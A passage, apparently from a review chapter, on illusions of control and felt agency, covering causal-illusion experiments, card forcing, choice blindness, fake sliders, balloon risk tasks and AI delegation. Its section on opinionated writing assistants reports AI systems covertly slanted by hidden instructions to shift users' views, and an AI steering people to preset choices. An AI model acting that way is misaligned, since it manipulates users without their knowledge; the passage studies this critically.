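In this example, 0.10 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5.

When ΔP is exactly zero, causal power is also zero, however common the outcome, so the formula by itself predicts no illusion in either of the 40-trial sessions described earlier. But it can magnify chance differences. If the light happens to come on in 16 of 20 trials with a press and 15 of 20 without, ΔP is 0.05 and causal power is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. If it comes on in 6 of 20 trials with a press and 5 of 20 without, ΔP is again 0.05 but causal power is only 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.07. People who judge causal power would therefore overestimate their influence more from the same chance difference when the outcome is common.

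Chance correlations between the drug and good outcomes cannot explain the outcome-density effect in Chow and colleagues' first experiment, because every block of ten patients had the same proportion of good outcomes with the drug as without it.

### Is the judgement reasonable?

Some of what looks like an illusion could be sensible use of prior knowledge. Buttons usually do something, and the instructions in these experiments suggest that the drug may work. A person who starts from that belief should not drop it entirely after 40 trials.

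The error depends on how common the outcome is, and a belief about what happens without the action explains this better than a general belief that actions work. A general belief would produce the same error whether a light comes on 75 percent of the time or 25 percent, since 40 trials carry as much information about ΔP in either case. Suppose instead that someone expects 30 percent of patients to recover untreated, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten untreated patients, three of whom recovered. She then sees 20 untreated patients, of whom 15 recover. Her estimate of recovery without treatment is (15 + 3)/(20 + 10) = 0.60. If 75 percent of treated patients also recover, she will conclude that the drug adds 15 percentage points.

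If only 8 patients go untreated and 6 of them recover, her estimate is 9/18 = 0.50 and the drug seems to add 25 percentage points. If recoveries are rare, 5 out of 20 in each row, her estimate is 8/30 ≈ 0.27 and the drug seems to do nothing. These numbers are illustrative, but one reasonable belief can produce a larger error when recoveries are common or few patients go untreated. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (2019) reports that what people expect to happen without the cause changes the strength of the illusion.

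Another defence is that one error is worse than the other. Pressing a useless button wastes a little effort, while ignoring a button that works means going without the light. If each press loses 1 point and the light earns 10, pressing is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of the light by more than 10 percentage points, so someone who is unsure may do well to keep pressing. People do respond to the drawbacks of acting. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment with two fictitious drugs in which participants gave the one without side effects more often, and those who frequently gave a drug thought it was more effective.

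If pressing a button does no harm, it can be reasonable to press it just in case, but that doesn't justify believing that it works. A person can take a harmless remedy and still say she has no idea whether it works. A false belief can also cause problems later. In an experiment that Chow and colleagues cite, people who had come to believe in a useless treatment were slower to notice that a second treatment worked.

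### Learning to try doing nothing

If people misjudge their influence because they neglect what happens when they don't act, they should judge it better once they pay attention to those occasions. They can estimate ΔP most precisely by acting half the time. When the outcome occurs on 76 percent of trials, as in the flash task, a person who presses on 44 of 50 trials can estimate ΔP with a standard error of about 0.19. Pressing on 25 trials reduces the standard error to 0.12.

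Simply telling people to do this seems to have little effect. Ratings in Blanco and colleagues' two groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

Teaching the reason for the comparison has worked better. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes a workshop in which researchers first fooled teenagers into believing that a miracle product had improved their physical and mental abilities. The researchers then revealed the trick and explained how to test such a claim, including the need to know how often the outcome occurs without the supposed cause. Half of the teenagers judged a fake medicine before the workshop and half after it, and those who judged it afterward showed a weaker illusion. They also gave the medicine to fewer patients and so saw more of what happened without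 it.

*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) reports that this change in behaviour seemed to account for part of the improvement. It cannot explain all the benefits of such teaching, because a later version for university students also helped in tasks where participants watched without choosing whom to treat. Those students must have made better use of the same evidence.

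The workshop taught the teenagers to distrust a bogus product, and the test then presented them with another one. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (2018) raises this similarity as an objection to the original study and examines whether the lesson carries over to less similar beliefs. It did to some extent among the university students, whose belief in certain paranormal claims also weakened.

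Telling people how the evidence was produced appears to help less. If people suspect that doctors gave a drug to the sickest patients, they might reasonably credit it with some effect even when treated and untreated patients recover equally often. Telling them that patients were assigned at random should remove that suspicion, but *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) found that this did not reduce the illusion. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (2025) found that the way the cases are presented does matter. Both results suggest that the illusion comes less from what people suspect about the patients than from how they combine the cases they have seen.

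## Can people feel they made a choice that was steered?

The physicians who tested a useless drug could see the AI labels that steered their decisions. But people do not notice every influence on their decisions, and when they miss one, they may feel the choice was entirely their own. That feeling is part of what Kong calls decision-level agency. Some of the best evidence about it comes from card tricks.

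### Forcing a card

Forcing is a magician's technique for leading a spectator to a particular card or object while she believes she is choosing freely. Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Mind control trick*, distinguish decision forces from outcome forces. A decision force makes the spectator more likely to choose the card the magician wants. An outcome force does not influence her decision but gives her the same card whatever she decides.

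Decision forces can fail. In the visual riffle force, the magician flips through a deck and shows one card for slightly longer than the rest. In live tests, 54 to 98 percent of people chose that card. In the mental priming force, the magician draws small threes and a diamond shape in the air while talking. Only 18 percent of people then thought of the three of diamonds, though fewer than 2 percent would by chance.

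Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested the position force in two experiments with 100 people each. The experimenter laid four cards face down in a row and asked the participant for one. The third card from the participant's left is the easiest to reach with the right hand, and 52 percent of people took it, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Those who took it reported feeling as free as people who took other cards. In the first experiment, they guessed that 40 percent of people would take the same card, but 55 percent did. People who took one of the other cards guessed 38 percent, but on average only 15 percent took each of those cards. The two groups made similar guesses, so people seem not to have known that a card's position mattered.

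The ratings of freedom are weaker evidence than they look. About 25 people in 100 would have taken the third card without the position effect, so position changed the choice of only about half of the 52 who took it. If being steered lowered a person's rating by 10 points, the average for those 52 would fall by about 5, which experiments of this size could easily miss.

Small changes in wording weakened the force. In the second experiment, where everyone had to use their right hand, 60 percent took the third card when the experimenter asked them to push a card towards her. When she asked them to choose a card and then push it, only 36 percent did, and this group also felt freer. People may therefore have some sense of whether they are deciding or just reaching. But the word "choose" could have raised the freedom ratings by itself, and the first experiment found no such difference in felt freedom.

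Outcome forces instead make the spectator's choice irrelevant to the card she gets. In the Criss-Cross force, the spectator lifts part of a deck and puts it down beside the rest. The magician places the bottom part crosswise on top of the part she lifted, distracts her with a question, then raises the upper pile and tells her to take the card beneath, which was on top of the deck from the start. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) compared 30 people who went through this procedure with 30 who received the card they had really cut to. Only two people in the forced group realised that the experimenter had forced the card. The two groups rated their control over the card about equally, at 47 out of 100 on average, and the data favoured no difference by about 4 to 1.

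Even the second group had only limited control, because they picked from face-down cards and could not aim for a particular one. A middling rating may reflect that uncertainty.

Equivoque, also called the magician's choice, relies on an ambiguous instruction. The magician puts a key and a wallet on the table and asks the spectator to touch one. If she touches the key, the magician leaves her with it. If she touches the wallet, the magician takes it away, which also leaves her with the key. In *The Magician’s Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn used four cards and two rounds of touching, and analysed the answers of 97 people. On average, participants rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. For nearly half of them, the experimenter had kept the touched cards in one round and removed the touched card in the other.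 This inconsistency did not lower their ratings of impact. When people explained why they had not felt more control, they typically said there had been only four cards to begin with.

Ratings of control were higher in the position force, at about 82. This makes sense, because anyone who reached for a different card would have got it. But the magician's hands also stayed out of the way in that trick, which may have made people feel more in control. Either way, a high rating of control over which card they got does not rule out that their decision was steered.

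### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists have also used card tricks to study how people explain their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. People pointed out only 13 percent of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70 percent of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment ended.

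Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that their explanations of swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in qualities such as certainty, detail or emotion. This failure to notice that an outcome differs from one's choice is called choice blindness. Later experiments found it with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone does not produce it.

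The swap came after the decision, so nobody had steered the choice of face. The experiment is still relevant because people who give a fluent reason for a choice may be inventing the reason on the spot, which makes their reasons poor evidence that the choice came from their own preferences.

Other researchers doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. Someone who receives the wrong photograph may think she made a mistake, or may not want to accuse the experimenter. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a computer. In the first experiment, the computer showed the rejected picture on 8 of 30 trials. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and later told them about the swaps and asked which trials had been affected. People identified swaps they had not mentioned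 at the time, and their pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not they had reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice swaps but stay silent.

The evidence for silent detection is good but not conclusive. People who have just learned about a trick may remember doubts they never had. A wider pupil shows that something unexpected registered, but the person may not have been aware of what it was. The pictures also stayed on the screen for five seconds, without any sleight of hand, which probably made the swaps easier to notice than in 2005. Even if many of the original participants noticed, they still defended choices they had not made, so the doubt about people's stated reasons remains.

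### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many decision forces work because people take the easiest option. An AI writing assistant can influence people similarly, since accepting a sentence is easier than composing one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media with half of these writers and against it with the other half.

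People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted, by 0.22 standard deviations with the assistant that favoured social media and by 0.19 in the other direction with the critical one. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The effect on the posts was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing, so laziness does not fully explain it.

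The researchers also asked the writers what they thought of the assistant.

| Writer's answer | Assistant shared her view | Assistant opposed her view |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| The assistant inspired or changed her thinking and argument | 34 percent | About 20 percent |

Most people clearly missed the slant, since 86 percent of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. It is harder to say how many people underestimated its influence on them. The favourable assistant raised the share of favourable answers by 10 percentage points, so it must have changed the answers of at least about one person in ten, but the number could be much larger. The share of writers who admitted influence could therefore be roughly right, although they may not be the people it influenced. The columns are also imprecise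 because people reported their earlier view only at the end, and the assistant had already shifted those reports slightly. Some people who seemed to agree with it from the start may therefore have changed their minds because of it.

Further experiments, published in March 2026, extended the finding to more contentious subjects, including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People again moved towards the assistant's position and tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when the researchers warned people about the bias before or after the task.

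In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how slanted writing assistants influence people. They interviewed 19 people who had just used one to write about social media, and showed each of them a replay of the session. Suggestions appeared about two seconds after writers stopped typing, often before they had worked out what to say next. The writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they did, they often accepted it and added an example from their own lives. Writers who disagreed sometimes argued against the suggestion, so it still determined their topic.

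The interviewees still felt in control, because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied being influenced, citing suggestions he or she had turned down. But writers could accept or reject only the ideas that the assistant showed them.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed the topics in 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Within each group, people also wrote more about the topics that appeared in their suggestions, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the assistant was continuing text that the writer had already begun. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to an assistant.

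An AI system can also steer people through conversation. Toida cites a 2026 experiment in which an AI used techniques adapted from magicians, such as narrowing the options with questions, to lead people to a target set in advance. The participants still reported a fairly high sense of agency.

### Does influence make a choice less one's own?

One could object that all choices have outside causes. Toida argues that if an outside influence were enough to remove agency, almost no choice would belong to the person who made it. Four cards in a row must lie in some order, and one will be the easiest to reach. People who write without an assistant also get their ideas from somewhere, perhaps a newspaper or a friend. A person can still make a choice when something has influenced it.

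This is a good reply to the view that influence alone takes away a person's choice. But some influences may still do so, and we need a way to tell which. Toida suggests considering, among other things, whether other options were really available, whether the person could reverse the choice and whether the influence was transparent.

By the standard of availability and reversibility, people have no control over the result of equivoque, because touching a different card would not have changed it, but they can still count as in control under the position force or with the slanted assistant. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees relied on this standard when they said they were in control because they could always change the text. The standard is too lenient, because a person can be free to reject every suggestion and still write about different things than she would have alone.

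Transparency is more demanding, but it can also fail to protect people. People in the 2026 experiments were warned that the assistant was biased, but their views shifted anyway, possibly because a warning does not supply the arguments that a biased assistant leaves out.

Another test is whether the person would endorse her choice if she knew how the influence had worked. Suppose a friend's argument changed how a woman voted. If reminded of this, she will probably stand by her vote because she still finds the argument convincing. If she learns instead that she picked a candidate because his name came first on the ballot, she may wish she could vote again. A choice can pass this endorsement test even if it had outside causes, as long as the person accepts how they affected her.

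A person may accept the result of a steered choice but not the method used to steer it. A spectator at a magic show can be happy with her card and still object to the trick. A writer might stand by what she wrote about online bullying but resent that the assistant never mentioned anything good about social media. The test should therefore include questions about both the result and the method.

Some of the writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews came close to taking this test. One noticed in the replay that he or she had moved away from a neutral position, and was "fine with it". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". But the researchers didn't reveal until after the interview that the assistant was slanted, so these writers approved of the result without knowing the most important fact about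 how it was produced.

The test would be unreliable even if people had full information, because the influence that steered a choice can also lead them to endorse it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people come to like an option more after choosing it. Grassi and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences can change even after they receive an option they did not choose. A writer whose opinion has shifted will judge her post by her new opinion, and may approve of it as a result. The test can also be wrong in the other direction, when someone disowns a reasonable choice because she is annoyed at having been deceived.

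In a fairer version, researchers would tell writers about the slant, show them what an assistant with the opposite slant would have suggested, and let them revise their posts and survey answers. If their views then returned to those of people who had written alone, this would suggest that they did not endorse the shift. A shift that persisted would be better evidence of endorsement than approval from people who had seen only one side, though the first suggestions might still be influencing the writers.

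## Can a design raise the feeling of control without giving more control?

A slanted writing assistant changes what people decide, but a designer can also leave people's control unchanged and alter only what they see or believe about the system. If they then feel more in control, the increase cannot come from having more control. Researchers have tried this with a flash of light, a fake slider and an AI system that did not exist. The flash raised felt control a little. The evidence for the slider and the fake AI is weaker, partly because many of these studies measured satisfaction or performance instead of felt control.

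### A flash that answers a key press

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had 24 people try to stop a black circle on a grey square by pressing a key to brake it as it crossed a screen. The key worked on only 15 of the 105 trials in each block. On the other 90, the computer stopped the circle at a random point near the square, regardless of the key press. Participants knew that some trials were automatic, but not which ones.

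On half of the automatic trials, the circle briefly turned white, which had no effect on where it stopped. In one block it flashed when the participant pressed the key, and in another it flashed at random moments. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves. A second experiment, with 24 new participants, compared the flashing circle with a white square that appeared just above the circle at each key press.

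| Automatic trials | Rating without the flash | Rating with the flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, circle flashes at the key press | 5.82 | 6.08 |
| Experiment 1, circle flashes at random | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| Experiment 2, circle flashes at the key press | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| Experiment 2, square appears at the key press | 4.97 | 5.16 |

A flash when participants pressed the key raised their feeling of control in both experiments. Random flashes lowered it, so the effect did not come merely from drawing attention to the circle. The small rise with the separate square was not statistically significant.

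The flash had a modest effect compared with how much control people claimed without it. In the first block of the table, they rated their control at 6.80 when the key braked the circle and at 5.82 when the key did nothing and there was no flash. The flash raised ratings by about a quarter of that difference. Greater success cannot explain the effect, because the circle stopped equally close to the square with and without a flash.

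Nakashima and Kumada suggest that when people know a system may be in charge, they consider whether it stopped the circle, and that a visible response to their key press makes this seem less likely. In a third experiment, people knew that the key always worked, and the flash made no difference, even when the brake came half a second late and ratings had dropped to about 4.

The inference was mistaken, though understandable, because a response to a key press usually means that the press has done something. The circle flashed only on trials that the computer controlled, while a trial without a flash had a 15 in 60 chance of being manual. Someone who had worked this out would have given lower ratings after a flash.

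Nakashima and Kumada also found that the flash raised ratings most for people whose ratings fell most under automation (correlation 0.43), and they suggest that such feedback could help people who feel left out. But they calculated both the fall and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. If someone's rating on those trials is too low by chance, both her fall and her gain look too large, so some correlation would appear even if the two were unrelated.

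### Settings and buttons that do not work

In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied controls for social media feeds, including some that worked at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. A slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity, but actually shuffled them, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

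A team that included Vaccaro later found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 adults in the United States a minute to browse a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake slider, no slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little difference.

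The fake slider in the original study may have pleased people because it let them see more posts. That feed showed only ten at a time, whereas people in the later study could keep scrolling. A slider that shuffles posts gives users control over which posts they see, but not the control it supposedly offers over how popular those posts are.

In the later study, 28 percent of people with the fake slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, and the working slider did no better. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. The data also do not quite rule out the possibility that it had no effect.

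Among the Twitter users, people who had a slider but did not use it still tended to feel more in control than people without one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these people took "I felt in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they had changed it. A single rating cannot show which of these a person meant.

Some public buttons do nothing either. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York City deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago, and that computerised controls have made many such buttons useless. Someone who always presses never finds out that the lights would have changed anyway. The magazine repeats the idea that these buttons comfort people with an illusion of control. That is plausible, but a button left over from an older system doesn't show that anyone designed it to comfort people, or that it does.

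### A small adjustment that counts

People often avoid a forecasting program once they know it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would make them more willing to use one. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and earned more if they were accurate. Most of them first chose between using their own forecasts and using a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

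| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Study 1, nothing | 32 percent |
| Study 1, replace 10 of the 20 | 73 percent |
| Study 1, change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76 percent |
| Study 2, nothing | 47 percent |
| Study 2, change each by up to 10 percentiles | 71 percent |
| Study 2, change each by up to 5 percentiles | 71 percent |
| Study 2, change each by up to 2 percentiles | 68 percent |

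People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. In a third study, people who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied with the process as people who could change them freely. Both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the model's forecasts.

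Unlike the fake slider, this control worked. If a participant moved a forecast by 2 percentiles, the forecast that determined her pay moved by 2 percentiles. But the effect on her pay was limited. In the second study, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so her adjustments could change it by at most 10 cents with a limit of 2 percentiles, and by at most 20 cents with a limit of 10. Participants knew how little they could change because they had to type out a sentence stating the limit before they chose.

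These studies measured what people chose and how satisfied they were, but not how much control they felt. About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, but the two limits may still have felt like different amounts of control. People also have a sensible reason to prefer an adjustable model, since they can always leave its forecasts alone. This explains why people want some control, but not why allowing adjustments five times as large led hardly any more people to choose the model.

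*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with forecasts of bicycle rentals. About 74 percent of people chose a model whose forecasts they could change by up to 50 bicycles, compared with 51 percent for a model they could not change. Showing people graphs of how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice.

Whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts improves accuracy depends on what they would otherwise do. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts did better because more of them used the model instead of their own, less accurate forecasts. In the first round of the third study, everyone had to work with the model, and people who could change its forecasts freely made larger errors than people who could not change them.

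In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Being able to adjust the recommendations raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate. People were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was furthest from the truth, which is when real control would have been most useful.

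### Believing that an AI is helping

Designers can also leave the interface unchanged and describe it differently. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) summarises experiments in which players felt more immersed in a game after reading a false description of how an AI adapted it, and a support system that did nothing made people think they performed better. Hsu and colleagues add that such effects appeared even when researchers described the AI as unreliable.

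These experiments don't show how believing in a helper affects people's feeling of control. The belief could raise it if they think they are doing better, or lower it if they credit the helper with their success.

In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) studied this question using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Twenty-seven people played a card game in which they turned over cards to win points and tried to avoid cards that lost points. In one condition, the experimenters told them that an AI system was monitoring their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to help them follow the cards as they were shuffled. In the other, the experimenters told them the system was off. The system did not exist, and the experimenters had rigged the game in both conditions, so the supposed help gave nobody more control.

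Afterwards, 14 people said they had fully believed in the system and another 11 had only minor suspicions. Alpha and low beta brain waves were slightly stronger when people thought they had help. Villa and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced people's sense of agency.

The recordings are poor evidence for this. Villa and colleagues report no ratings of agency, so they rely on earlier research linking brain waves to agency, mostly in movement tasks. In one of the studies they cite, stronger alpha and beta waves were associated with more agency, which would reverse their conclusion. They also contradict their own analysis in places, describing the waves as weaker when people believed in the AI. Listening for sounds that never came could have changed people's brain activity without affecting their sense of agency.

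It is also doubtful that people thought the system had helped much. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that it had improved their performance was 4.11. Villa and colleagues treat this as clearly positive because they compare it with 3, but the midpoint is 4. The belief may still have affected people, since *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, the original report on the experiment, found that they took more risks when they expected help.

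### Is cosmetic control acceptable?

Cosmetic control is easiest to defend when people would agree to the deception. Hsu and colleagues call this "benevolent deception". A player wants to enjoy the game and may not mind that a power-up did nothing. Hsu and colleagues also imagine a feed that ignores requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the assumption that she would endorse this to protect her health. That assumption is riskier, because the platform decides for her and she cannot object to something she does not know about.

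Nakashima and Kumada give a different reason to raise operators' feeling of control. Operators who feel uninvolved in a machine's work may stop paying attention and then struggle to take over when it fails. Feedback that maintains their sense of agency might keep them engaged. But Nakashima and Kumada also warn that operators who feel control they don't have may become careless and cause accidents.

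Their experiments better support the warning. An operator who may have to take over needs to know whether she or the machine is braking, and the flash made people more inclined to credit themselves for what the machine had done. Nobody in the experiments had to take over from a failing system, so the benefit remains untested. Feedback on key presses also cannot help a supervisor who only watches.

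Misleading controls do more harm when people rely on them for something important. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that let users share data with "Friends Only", but Facebook still passed the data to outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. A fake popularity slider could also mislead someone who uses it to judge how widely people share a news story. If users blame themselves when a setting fails, as some did in Vaccaro and colleagues' study, they have less reason to complain or to look for one that works.

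One way to separate these cases is to ask, as with steered choices, whether people would still accept the control if they knew how it worked. They would probably accept the power-up but not the privacy setting. A crossing button that does nothing is harder to judge. Pressing it takes almost no effort, but people who learn that some buttons are fake may stop pressing those that work.

Designers can often avoid the problem by offering a small amount of real control. Most people accepted Dietvorst and colleagues' model even though they knew they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) conclude in *Am I in Control?* that small design changes to the TikTok feed can support users' sense of agency. The change participants liked best, splitting the scrolling feed into pages, had subtler effects. Even Nakashima and Kumada's flash could avoid misleading people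 if the screen also showed whether the person or the computer had stopped the circle, but it might then no longer make people feel more in control.

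## Does feeling in control change what people do?

A flash or a fake slider matters more if the feeling of control it produces changes how people act. Researchers have linked that feeling to risk-taking, poor trading and good supervision of machines. But most of them did not vary people's sense of agency on its own, so it is often unclear whether the feeling influenced the behaviour.

### Inflating a balloon

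Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used a game in which people inflate an on-screen balloon. Each pump earns a small sum, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable size, and the player then earns nothing from it. People who take more risks let the balloon grow larger before they stop.

In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for every pump or pressed once and let the computer continue until they stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces risk-taking. But players pumping by hand can safely pause to think, whereas the computer keeps pumping until they stop it, so they may stop it early to leave a safety margin. This experiment did not measure the sense of agency.

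The second experiment had 43 students. The computer always did the pumping, at ten pumps a second, and players could stop it at any time with the space bar. The conditions differed only in how the pumping started. After each balloon, players rated on a seven-point scale how much they had felt in control of the inflation.

| How the pumping started | Felt control | Average pumps, unburst balloons |
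|---|---|---|
| By itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |
| The player pressed a set key when prompted | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| The player pressed a set key whenever she liked | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| The player pressed any key whenever she liked | 5.12 | Not significantly different from the others |

Players had the same control over when to stop, and so over how much risk to take, in all four versions. The differences in risk-taking were very small. At ten pumps a second, the gap between 20.5 and 21.7 pumps is about an eighth of a second, and a player who had just pressed a letter key may have needed some of that time to reach the space bar. Players felt most in control when they could also choose the key, but they did not take reliably more risk.

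Chen and Zhang used a mediation analysis to argue that the sense of agency explains the effect of automation. The analysis fits two equations:

- felt control = constant + a × level of automation + error
- pumps = constant + c × level of automation + b × felt control + error

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the change in pumping that is statistically linked to felt control, and c is the direct effect. The indirect effect was −0.44 pumps for each step up in automation (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.36), and the direct effect was not significant. Chen and Zhang therefore conclude that the sense of agency completely mediates the effect. Felt control fell by about 0.45 points per step, so b was roughly 1, meaning that one more point of felt control went with about one more pump.

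The experimenters controlled the level of automation, so a is good evidence that automation lowered the ratings of control. But b is only a correlation between ratings and pumps, and the number of pumps could have influenced the ratings instead. Players gave their ratings after each balloon, when they already knew the result. The analysis included only balloons that had not burst, and for those the number of pumps determined how much the player had just won. Success raises ratings of control in other tasks, so a large win may have made players feel more in control. The analysis also pooled balloons from all the players, so b could reflect differences between players, if confident players both pump more and give higher ratings.

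The third experiment, with 51 students, varied how often players received a warning when the balloon was about halfway to bursting.

| Chance of a warning | Felt control | Average pumps, unburst balloons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.46 | 32.5 |
| 50 percent | 3.72 | 34.6 |
| 80 percent | 3.91 | 37.4 |

Players with more reliable warnings felt more in control and pumped more. Even in Chen and Zhang's analysis, felt control accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on pumping (0.55 of 2.69 pumps per step). The rest may come from the information in the warning, which appeared at 45 to 55 percent of the balloon's capacity. A player who saw it at the 30th pump could work out that the balloon would last until at least the 54th. She could then keep pumping without taking more risk, and the number of burst balloons did not differ significantly between the conditions. She also had more actual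 control over her winnings, so her higher rating of control may have been accurate.

Chen and Zhang report that an earlier study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found the opposite, that people felt more agency when a system was less reliable. They suggest that the results differed because the unreliable system in that study gave false alarms, while theirs missed dangers.

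Two earlier balloon experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. Damen (2019) and Karsh and colleagues (2021) varied how quickly the balloon responded to a key press. People took more risks when it responded immediately, and in Karsh and colleagues' experiment this happened even though participants did not notice the delays. A quick response normally strengthens the sense of agency, but it may also encourage people to keep pressing for other reasons. According to Chen and Zhang, most earlier studies of this kind did not measure how much agency people felt.

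### Traders and a chart that moved by itself

An illusion of control could also affect how well people do their jobs. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) gave a computer task to 107 traders in four organisations. According to the finance blog Daily Speculations, the traders typed while a chart moved on the screen, then said how much their typing had influenced it. The typing had no effect on the chart. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2014) adds that the sample came from London banks and included 55 managers.

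Traders who claimed more influence over the chart earned less, and their managers rated their performance lower. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues conclude that the illusion of control is harmful, at least in trading.

The study is correlational, so it cannot show that the illusion made anyone trade badly. Traders who examine evidence carefully might both be less prone to the illusion and make better trades. The task also measured a general tendency rather than how much control people felt over their actual trades.

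Like a game of chance, the task could reveal only overestimates of control. A version in which typing sometimes had an effect could also reveal underestimates. If traders who underestimated their influence also earned less, the problem would be poor judgement of control rather than feeling too much in control.

### Letting a machine report the dice

People may also behave differently when they feel less involved in what is done on their behalf. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people in the United States report ten die rolls. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program.

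| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95 percent |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | About 75 percent |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train it | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

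Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how dishonest people feel when they cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. This explanation does not fully account for the drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

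Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have appeared honest only 14 percent of the time. The results were similar when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they compared the size of the reports, but random settings would inflate the reports too. Most people probably did not choose at random, but the 15 percent figure may overstate how many set out to cheat.

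A weaker sense of agency could also explain the cheating. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that losing agency could be a form of moral disengagement, in which people stop holding themselves to their usual standards. Köbis and colleagues asked people afterwards how much control they had felt over the process and the outcome, and how guilty and responsible they felt, but did not test whether felt control explained the cheating. They could not clearly interpret their measures of moral emotions.

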